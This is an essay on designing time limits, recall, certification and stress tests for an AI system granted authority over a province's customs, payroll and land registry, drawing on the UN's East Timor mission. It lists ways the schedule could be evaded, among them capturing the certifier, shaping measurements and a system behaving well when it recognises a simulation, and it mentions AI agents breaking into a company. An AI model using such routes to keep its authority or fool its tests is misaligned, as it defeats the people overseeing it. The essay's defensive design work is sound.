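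The staffing figures below come from the United Nations' *UN inaugurates new public service commission for East Timor* and *Selection of East Timorese Top Civil Servant* (2000), UN News (2001), a United Nations summary of January 2002, and an UNTAET fact sheet (2002).

| Date | Who held power | Timorese civil servants |
|---|---|---|
| March 2000 | The UN administrator, with a Timorese advisory council | About 7,000 hires expected that year |
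| November 2000 | Since July, a cabinet of four Timorese and four UN members; the administrator had the final say | About 6,000, or 60 per cent of the posts in the budget; 23 per cent of the 900 most senior posts filled |
| June 2001 | The same | More than 9,000 of 10,554; over half of managerial posts filled |
| January 2002 | Since 20 September 2001, an all-Timorese Council of Ministers; the administrator still had to approve its decisions | 9,633 |
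| April 2002 | The same | About 11,000 |

Overall recruitment was not far behind the mission's plan, but about 700 of the 900 most senior posts were still empty in November 2000. That month, Vieira de Mello told the Security Council that skilled Timorese abroad were reluctant to come home to a lower standard of living (United Nations, 2000). In December the four Timorese cabinet members threatened to resign. One of them, João Carrascalão, complained that they had no support staff and that foreigners made most of the decisions.

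UNTAET stayed well past its first end date, but it kept to 20 May 2002 once the Security Council endorsed that date for independence. The Council had also warned that leaving too early could destabilise the country, according to the United Nations' *Council Endorses Proposal to Declare East Timor’s Independence 20 May 2002*. Vieira de Mello told the Council that UNTAET's budget was roughly ten times the national budget, and that the new state could not sustain that level of support.

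The UN therefore ended its authority on the agreed date but left advisers behind. According to the United Nations, a successor mission had up to 100 civilian experts in core functions and was supposed to hand over all its operational work within two years. Alkatiri (2002), in *Statement to Security Council*, described those 100 functions, equivalent to less than 1 per cent of the civil service, as vital to the continued functioning of the government he was about to lead. A United Nations document shows that the mission's 2004–05 budget still paid for 58 civilian advisers. The mission closed in May 2005 and a smaller UN office took over, according to the Timorese monitoring group La'o Hamutuk.

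### The crisis of 2006

In 2006 soldiers dismissed from the army took part in riots that killed at least 25 people. About 150,000 people fled their homes, foreign troops returned, and the UN set up a new mission. Lemay-Hebert sees the collapse of the security forces as evidence of the limits of building a state from outside with little local participation.

Howard judges UNTAET more favourably. She agrees that its early reliance on foreign staff was a serious mistake, but argues that it learned from criticism and carried out most of its mandate. She says the UN had to act as the state because the officials who had run the Indonesian administration had left en masse. She also notes that by 2013 the economy had grown by more than 10 per cent a year for five years, and cites a World Bank finding that countries usually take 15 to 30 years to recover from this kind of conflict.

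The two accounts are easier to reconcile if the officials who fled in 1999 had held most of the senior posts. East Timor would then have had plenty of clerks but few managers, which fits the vacancies in November 2000. The UN would have been right that the territory lacked senior staff, but wrong to treat it as if it had no civil servants at all.

The riots are weak evidence that the UN transferred civilian posts too late, because they began with a dispute in the army four years after independence. The courts are more revealing, because all 22 Timorese judges failed their evaluations in January 2005 after more than four years on probation. Late appointment was not their main problem, since they had been in office nearly as long as anyone in the new state, and that time in the post had not been enough to teach them the work.

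The World Bank's projects did better. Howard reports that Timorese took part at every level of planning, and that by independence the projects had largely met their targets in health, education and other sectors. This comparison suggests that early participation helps, though reopening a clinic is probably easier than training a judge.

Chesterman objects to demanding local ownership from the start. He argues that if local people could already run the territory, it would not need a transitional administration, so local control has to be the end rather than the means. That seems right about final authority, but people can practise a job before they have final authority over it. For example, a customs officer can assess the value of a cement shipment while the AI system is still legally in charge.

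### Losing skills that people already had

East Timor had too few trained managers to begin with. An AI administrator could also erode skills that the province already has.

The best-known recent evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to point out possible growths in the bowel. Afterwards, doctors performed some colonoscopies with the AI and some without. The study compared unaided procedures from the three months before the AI arrived with those from the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

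The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent) before the AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) afterwards. The drop was 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload may explain some of the drop. It also cannot show whether the doctors had become less able or were just paying less attention when the AI was off, or whether they recovered later. Still, a decline of this size within three months among experienced doctors is worrying for a province that plans to use its system for 24 months.

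Some skills last better than others. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. The pilots could still handle the aircraft fairly well, but many struggled with mental tasks such as tracking their position without a map display. A customs officer might likewise remember how to search a truck but no longer know when to doubt an invoice.

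Office work may follow the same pattern. In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues studied an accounting firm that stopped using software that had automated part of its work. The firm discovered only then how much its accountants had forgotten. None of these cases shows how fast a payroll clerk or land registrar would lose skill, so the province should measure its own officials' skills from the first month.

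Clerks can also become unable to follow their own records if the system arranges the files for its own searches. New recruits are especially at risk because they may never have handled a claim without the system.

The human offices may also lose their funding, because an AI administrator may be so cheap that the council sees no point in paying for them. In East Timor, by contrast, the new state could not afford to replace its administrator because it was so expensive. If the council cuts 20 customs posts, it saves 20 salaries every month, and the harm appears only when the system leaves and new recruits need a year's training. The statute should therefore set aside money for these posts before the system starts work.

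### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this worry to whole societies. People influence governments and companies partly by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems do most of that work, institutions will have less reason to serve people's interests. The paper argues that people could lose nearly all their influence this way, perhaps permanently, even if no AI system tries to seize power.

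The losses in different areas could also reinforce one another. A company that replaces its workers with AI gains an advantage over competitors that don't, and can spend some of its profits lobbying for rules that favour automation. Citizens whose labour no longer matters would have less money and bargaining power to oppose them.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubted that this would happen if developers could easily make each AI system do what its user intended, because people could then ask their own systems where events were heading and act on the answer. The paper's argument is strongest against this reply under competition, since a company may understand the danger and still automate because its rivals will.

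In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) instead expect AI to spread slowly through the economy, which would leave time to adapt. They also expect more and more human work to consist of controlling AI. But people can control a system only if they understand the work it does, and the colonoscopy study suggests that they may lose this understanding unless they work to maintain it.

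The paper's claim about permanent loss is speculative, but the delegating body can accept a more modest version of the argument without settling that question. A council that needs its customs officers has to listen when they refuse to seize a rival's goods without papers. If the council no longer needs the officers, their refusal no longer restrains it.

### Counting the officers

Suppose the customs office starts with 40 trained officers, 12 per cent leave each year, and nobody replaces them. After five years, about 53 per cent (0.88⁵) remain. Five years exceeds the statute's 36-month cap, but the legislature can repeal that cap.

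Some of those who stay will also fall out of practice. If 15 per cent of the remaining competent officers drop below standard each year, each year's competent share will be 0.88 × 0.85 = 0.748 of the previous year's.

| Years without recruitment or practice | Still employed | Still employed and competent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 77% (31 officers) | 56% (22) |
| 3 | 68% (27) | 42% (17) |
| 5 | 53% (21) | 23% (9) |

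If the flat-rate fallback needs at least 25 competent officers, the office falls below that minimum in month 20, before the first term ends, even though the payroll lists enough officers for more than three and a half years. The council should therefore count only officers who have recently passed a test.

A full handover needs more people. If the border handles 9,000 cargoes a month and an officer takes an hour to value each one, the office would need about 51 officers working 22 eight-hour days a month. To grow from 40 officers to 51 in two years while replacing those who leave, it would have to add about 11 trained officers a year, even if practice kept everyone competent. Training takes a year, so the first recruits have to begin training before the system starts operating.

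### Keeping officials in practice

From the first day, people should decide at least a set share of cases themselves. The lottery that protects the benchmarks already sends one cargo in ten to human officers. That comes to 900 a month, or about 22 for each of the 40 officers. They should record their own valuation before they see the system's, and an independent appraiser should tell them within a week whether they were right. Otherwise they could spend years in the job and learn little, as the Timorese judges did.

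If one in ten cargoes were complicated, an officer would see only about two complicated ones a month. The lottery could draw more of them, identifying them by the type of goods on the cargo list so that the system does not decide what counts as complicated. The certifier would have to leave these extra cases out of the officers' overall score, or the officers would look worse than they are.

This practice takes 900 officer-hours a month, or nearly three working days per officer. If the system values 98 per cent of cargoes correctly and the officers 92.5 per cent, the practice also causes about 50 extra mistakes a month and lowers overall accuracy from 98 to about 97.5 per cent. This seems acceptable for customs. In the land registry, where mistakes are harder to undo, a second official should check each practice ruling before it takes effect, which would roughly double the staff time.

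The province should also run each service without the AI on one announced day a month. Officers who work on single cases learn to value cargo, but not to manage a queue or cover for a sick colleague. Unlike recall drills, which test whether officials can stop the system suddenly, these days give managers time to plan, try a different arrangement and discuss what went wrong. With 25 officers on duty, customs would clear 200 of the day's 300 trucks, and the other 100 would wait overnight. The officers would make about 11 more mistakes than the system would on those 200 cargoes.

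The third procedure is to give an outside body, such as a foreign national archive, a readable copy of the province's data and the system's rules. The contractor would update the copy every week. Once a quarter, two clerks who had never used the system would try to rework ten old decisions using only the copy. If they failed, the contractor would have to correct the files at its own expense. The archive would need strong security, because someone could use a list of families with disputed houses to harm them.

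Readable rules may be less accurate than the system's own method. If a written valuation table were right 96 per cent of the time and the system 98 per cent, using only the table would add about 160 mistakes across the 8,100 cargoes the system handles each month. For customs, the province could let the system use its better method and keep the table up to date as a fallback. The land registry should use only rules that its clerks can read and apply, even if some rulings take longer, because families need to be able to contest the rulings. New rules would take effect a day after they reached the archive, which would give smugglers an extra day to exploit any gap.

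Finally, the system should return its functions one at a time. If the certifier's month-18 report is favourable, the finance office could take over payroll in month 19 and the registry could take over uncontested land sales in month 21. Customs could follow at the start of month 23, and disputed land claims at the end of month 24. East Timor's all-Timorese Council of Ministers ran the government for eight months before independence, while UNTAET was still there to help.

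Returning services in stages is slower and more expensive than a single handover, because staff have to keep human offices connected to the services the system still runs. Taking customs back two months early would also mean about 900 more wrong valuations than waiting until the last day. But the province would face one set of problems at a time, and the system would still be available to answer questions about old files.

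If the finance office missed its first payday in month 19, some members would want to use the renewal vote to extend the system's authority over everything. But postponing the first transfer until after the vote would mean members knew less when they voted, just as postponing the customs test would. It seems better to keep the transfer in month 19 and use the bank fallback if the first human payroll fails.

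## Combining the mechanisms and testing the whole design

The finance office's first payday in month 19 is one of about a dozen dates that the province has to coordinate. The schedule below assumes a favourable report from the certifier in month 18. Without one, the early handovers planned for months 19, 21 and 23 move to the end of month 24.

| When | Who acts | If nobody acts | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
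| Before month 1 | The council and donors appoint the certifier, set aside money for the human posts and run the stress test described below; the first recruits start training | The system gets no keys | Existing offices charge flat-rate duties, with visiting officers |
| Every week | The delegating body's server issues a new key | The old key stops working | Staff run the service as they do in a recall drill |
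| Every quarter | The duty official runs a drill for each service; two clerks rework old decisions from the archive | The certifier runs both within two weeks | Staff repeat whatever they failed |
| Month 12 | The certifier counts the officials who have recently passed a test | The council assumes that it has too few | Donors book visiting officers for month 24 |
| Month 18 | The certifier reports on every service | The council prepares the simplest handover for each | Flat-rate duties, repeated payroll, land sales recorded by hand |
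| Months 18 to 21 | The council and donors may vote on an extension | The term ends in month 24 | None needed |
| Month 19 | The finance office takes over payroll | The system keeps it until month 24 | The bank repeats the last approved payroll for up to three months |
| Month 21 | The registry takes over uncontested land sales | The system keeps them until month 24 | Clerks record sales by hand |
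| Start of month 22 | The system loses its power to make general rules, and a human must sign its land rulings | The limits take effect automatically | Unsigned claims wait for the tribunal |
| Start of month 23 | The customs office takes over the border | The system keeps it until the end of month 24 | The existing valuation table, then a flat rate |
| End of month 24 | The tribunal takes over disputed land claims; the last key expires | The authority ends anyway | Claims wait |
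| Month 27 | The certifier applies the end-state test; the province pays the last fifth of the fee | The province keeps the money | The contractor supplies whatever is missing |
| Month 36 | The latest possible end, after every extension | The authority ends anyway | As in month 24 |

Inaction prolongs the system's work only in the three early handovers, and then by six months at most.

Three scheduled changes clash. The old valuation table lapses 60 days after the customs handover, on about the last day of month 24. The last key expires and the tribunal takes over the disputed claims that same night. Giving the customs office 75 days would move its deadline into month 25, when fewer people are trying to reach the contractor.

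The schedule also needs a rule for tasks that the council adds later. Rost describes how a legislature may keep giving new tasks to a system that does well, by ordinary democratic votes, until little remains for anyone else. Crises and vague boundaries between tasks can have the same effect. If the council gives the customs system vehicle registration in month 10, the system should give up that task in month 24 with the rest. An extension should cover only services that the system still runs, so that a vote in month 20 cannot return payroll from the finance office to the system.

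### Six ways around the schedule

People who want the system to stay can expand the exit requirements, as happened when Bosnia's rule-of-law requirement grew to cover matters its sponsors had never listed. They can shape the measurements by choosing which cargoes the human officers see. They can capture the certifier without a bribe, since the League of Nations' experts judged Iraq ready for independence largely on Britain's word. They can make the council afraid to let the system's authority expire. They can also replace the holder but keep the office, as Bosnia's sponsors did in 2026, or arrange an exit in name only, as when the supervisor of Brčko closed his office but kept his powers.

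In the table, "stops" means the mechanism defeats the evasion if it works as designed, "limits" means it makes the evasion harder or less rewarding, and a dash means the mechanism does little against it.

| | Moving the bar | Shaping the measurements | Capturing the certifier | Making expiry look dangerous | Replacing the holder but keeping the office | Leaving in name only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
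| Expiry date and total cap | Stops | Limits | Limits | Limits | Stops | – |
| Benchmarks fixed in advance | Stops | Limits | – | – | – | – |
| Independent certifier | – | Limits | Limits | Limits | – | Limits |
| Recall, with drills | – | – | – | Limits | Stops | – |
| Officials kept in practice | – | Limits | – | Limits | – | Limits |
| End-state test | – | – | – | – | Limits | Limits |

Nothing fully prevents four of the six problems. The system runs the territory where its successors learn, so it can always affect their results a little. A certifier can be wrong or gullible even if the terms of appointment are perfect. The end-state test can show that officials are copying their adviser, but it can't make them think for themselves.

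The most serious gap is probably that expiry can be made to look dangerous, because the council and the donors can repeal the cap if they are frightened enough. A statute that prevented repeal would also leave the province helpless in a real emergency. The best defence is experience, because council members who have watched customs run without the system for a night every quarter have some basis for judging a prediction of disaster.

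### When safeguards fail together

Several partial safeguards can together provide strong protection if they fail for different reasons. Suppose expiry, certification, recall and the trained successor each fail 10 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, all four fail together 0.01 per cent of the time (0.1⁴).

Engineers distrust this kind of multiplication. Two backup pumps in the same basement will both stop in the same flood, which is a common-cause failure. The usual correction is the beta factor. Lagos and Ávila (2026), in *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure*, credit it to Fleming and note that it is still the default in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers safety-related electronic systems. The model divides each component's failures into those that affect it alone and those that take down the whole group. Beta (β) is the share that takes down the group.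 If each of *n* safeguards fails with probability *q*, the chance that all of them fail is roughly

β*q* + ((1 − β)*q*)ⁿ.

With four safeguards, *q* = 0.1 and β = 0.2, the probability that all four fail is 0.02 + 0.08⁴, or about 2 per cent. That is 200 times the figure for independent failures, even though each safeguard is equally reliable in both cases.

| Share of failures with a common cause | All four safeguards fail | All five fail, if the province adds another of the same kind |
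|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 0.001% |
| 5% | 0.51% | 0.50% |
| 20% | 2.00% | 2.00% |
| 50% | 5.00% | 5.00% |

Lagos and Ávila call the 5 per cent case realistic for well-designed equipment, the 20 per cent case "poorly separated" and the 50 per cent case "stressed". When 20 per cent of failures are shared, adding a fifth safeguard of the same kind achieves almost nothing. A much less reliable safeguard, failing 30 per cent of the time, would cut the risk from 2 per cent to 0.6 per cent if it shared no cause of failure with the others. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) likewise conclude that AI safety researchers should often prefer a method that fails in unusual ways to a more reliable one that fails when the others do.

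Nobody knows the beta factor of a council and a certifier, so the 20 per cent used here is an illustration. Even for equipment, engineers generally have very little information about shared failures, according to *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013). *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* (2022) describes a method for the digital controls of nuclear plants in which engineers grade eight features of a design. Beta ranges from 0.001 when every feature gets the best grade to 0.3 when every feature gets the worst.

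The model also assumes that every shared failure disables all the safeguards, but a real cause might disable only two. Lagos and Ávila compared six models with the same rate of joint failure for any two components. In a system of 30 components at the 20 per cent level, the average number lost in the first failure ranged from 1.24 to 6. So the province could learn how often recall and certification fail together and still not know how often all the safeguards do.

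It can at least look for shared causes of failure. The system pays the judge who can suspend it. The contractor may maintain the network that carries a recall order to the bank. In a province short of trained people, the same customs manager may run the drills, train the recruits and give evidence to the certifier, so all three safeguards suffer if she takes a job abroad. Each of these problems has a cheap remedy, such as a separate phone line to the bank. But *Modelling common cause failures of large digital I&C systems* (2014) warns that diversity reduces common-cause failures without eliminating them.

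Even if the certifier's AI system and the governing one come from different developers, both could fail for the same reason, because the developers may train them in much the same way. Dung and Mai compared seven safety methods against seven conditions that might defeat them. Three of the cheapest methods, which train a model on human ratings, on AI ratings or under a weaker supervisor, were vulnerable to the same five conditions. The analysis is theoretical, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory, but it suggests that the certifier should have people check a sample of its AI system's findings.

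### Does everything depend on understanding the system?

Rost argues that if an AI system is so much more capable than people that nobody can evaluate it, several checks on it fail together for the same reason. Citizens can accept its reasons only if they can follow them, overseers can hold it to account only if they can judge its work, and people can contest a decision only if they can tell that something is wrong with it. A central bank, by contrast, may explain itself badly and still have to answer to legislators. Rost thinks that the system's acceptance of shutdown, the limits on its mandate and the resilience of the wider government can also fail, but for separate reasons.

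The province's mechanisms differ in how much they depend on understanding the system. Expiry requires almost no understanding, because the bank's computer only has to compare two dates. Blycha and colleagues point out that a credential lapses at its stated limit without further contact, whereas a revocation has to reach everyone who might still accept the credential. An importer can read an expiry date in the statute two years ahead, but may not hear about a Tuesday recall until Thursday. Blycha and colleagues add that, at common law, a person who deals with an agent in good faith, unaware that its authority has ended, may still be able to hold the principal to the bargain.

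Recall needs somewhat more understanding, since somebody has to suspect a fault. A truck driver can do that without knowing how the system values cement. Certification needs the most, though less than one might expect from Rost's argument. The certifier mainly examines human officers, and people can judge whether another person has valued a cargo correctly. His argument applies fully when the certifier must judge whether the system is quietly influencing the results, or whether a well-written land ruling is sound.

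So losing understanding of the system need not disable every mechanism at once, which is a good reason to tie the exit to a date. But every mechanism, including the date, also depends on competent staff, and a shortage of them could defeat the whole design even if everyone understood the system.

### Testing before the grant

The delegating body can look for such weaknesses before the system has any power. A team hired by the certifier could run a stress test over about three months, starting with simulated handovers. Engineers would connect a copy of the system to a model of the border, the bank and the registry, let the copy's term expire, and record whether any of its decisions took effect afterwards. The simulations should include a power cut, a broken key server, a forged extension order and an official who doesn't answer the phone.

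Thorough tests of a system can easily leave out how it handles change. According to Blycha and colleagues, the published tests of one government "harness", software that constrains a model's answers, did not cover what happened when an entry expired, a policy changed or a new model replaced the old one.

The system might recognise a simulation and behave well, so in half of the runs a hostile team should take its place, with all its credentials and files, and try to pay one salary after midnight. This tests whether the bank refuses the payment when someone is certainly trying to make it.

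The runs should involve all the safeguards at once, and the people who operate them, because testing each safeguard alone cannot reveal a shared cause of failure. If all four fail together 2 per cent of the time, there is a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once in 150 runs. If they fail together 0.01 per cent of the time, the chance is about 1.5 per cent, so a single total failure would be strong evidence of a common cause. Three teams that each played one compressed handover an afternoon would need ten weeks to complete the 150 runs. People are calmer in an exercise than on a real payday, so even a result with no total failures would understate the risk.

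At the same time, the delegating body can commission a hostile review of the statute's text, paying outside lawyers for every way they find to keep the system deciding after month 24 without breaking the statute. The lawyers might suggest relabeling its decisions as recommendations that an officer countersigns in 14 seconds, or arguing that a court challenge suspends the expiry date. The drafters would close each gap and send the text back until a new set of lawyers found nothing serious.

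The last exercise rehearses what happens when the certifier is wrong. In one version, it passes a customs office that gets only 60 per cent of valuations right, and the organisers measure how long the council takes to notice. An appraiser could check the office by revaluing 20 random cargoes and raising an alarm if she finds five or more errors. This would flag the bad office 95 per cent of the time, and an office that is 90 per cent accurate about 4 per cent of the time. In the other version, the certifier fails a competent office, and the organisers watch whether the council uses the result to plan the handover, as the statute intends, or starts drafting an extension.

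Some results should stop the grant until the province has fixed the cause and repeated the whole test:

- any payment, release or land entry by the system takes effect after its term;
- the lawyers find a way to prolong its authority without a new vote, and the drafters cannot close it;
- all the safeguards fail in the same run;
- the council cannot recover from a wrong certificate within a month.

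A failed fallback is more serious. If the province cannot collect flat-rate duties and repeat a payroll for 60 days with its own staff and any it has firmly arranged to borrow, it cannot safely let the system's authority lapse, and everyone will know it. In that case, it should not grant the authority at all. This rule is hardest on the places that most need help, but the delegating body can apply it to one service at a time. Repeating a payroll takes few people, so payroll might pass while the province is still recruiting customs staff.

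### The case against delegating

A design could pass all of these tests and still be a mistake. In *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) argue that governments can never legitimately delegate some decisions to an algorithm, however good it is. This "Non-Delegable Core" covers decisions that determine fundamental rights, exercise coercive power, have irreversible consequences or need moral judgement that nobody can specify in advance. They argue that somebody has to answer for these decisions and a machine cannot, so a human must be "constitutively present in the act of deciding". They leave open whether a machine could decide such cases well.

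Engin and colleagues consider three replies. Humans may have written the rules, but the rules did not foresee these cases. A second AI system may check the first, but this lengthens the chain without ending it at a person. They accept that a good algorithm may be more consistent and easier to inspect than an office full of clerks, but say that this improves the decisions without making anyone answerable for them. They also warn that the problem gets worse as the systems improve, because officials have less reason to question them. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government gradually removed human review from automated welfare debt notices. Hundreds of thousands of the debts turned out to be unlawful, and it took a Royal Commission to establish who was accountable.

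An exit condition doesn't answer this objection, because a family that loses its house to a machine's ruling in month 5 gains nothing when the system leaves in month 24. Disputed land claims meet at least three of the four criteria, so the province should probably keep them out of the grant and give them to the human tribunal from the first day. But if 4,100 claims are waiting and the tribunal settles five a day, 220 days a year, the last family will wait nearly four years. Engin and colleagues themselves accept that a government can fail the public by declining to use a capable system. The system could still assemble files and find missing documents to help the tribunal work faster, as long as the tribunal's members make the decisions themselves.

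Most customs valuations fall outside the core, because the province can refund a duty. But Engin and colleagues extend their argument to patterns that no single decision reveals, such as slightly higher valuations for traders from one ethnic group. They require continuous monitoring for these patterns by an institution with the power to correct them. The certifier only samples occasionally, so the province would need a permanent human auditor for customs.

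A second objection is that a forced exit harms people if the system governs better than its successors. This harm is real, since handing over customs causes about 500 extra mistakes a month at the accuracy rates assumed for the province. Rost treats good results as the strongest argument for AI government, but replies that people need an independent standard to know that the results are good. He adds that a far more capable system may be the only one able to judge whether the standard still measures what people care about. In the province, officers who appraise a share of the cargoes themselves provide that standard. If the council kept the system because it was better and let the officers go, it would soon be unable to tell whether the system was still better.

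Rost also notes that a community may reasonably prefer to govern itself even when someone else would do it more efficiently. This argument is persuasive for customs duties but much less so for a service where mistakes kill people. A province that used an AI system to dispatch ambulances might want a longer term and closer monitoring. The schedule allows the council and the donors to choose this openly, but they would have to vote for it.

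A written condition cannot by itself bind a system able to ignore it, and this is the most radical objection to exit conditions. The conditions work by binding the bank, the customs posts and the registry, which can refuse an expired key whether or not the system agrees that its term is over.

The protection lasts only as long as those institutions can keep the system out. AI agents broke into the technology company Hugging Face in July 2026, and a provincial bank is probably no harder to enter. The hostile team in the stress test should therefore try to break in using AI tools at least as capable as the administrator, and try again whenever the contractor installs a new model. If the team gets into the bank and nobody can keep it out, better drafting will not help, and the province should not give the system the authority.
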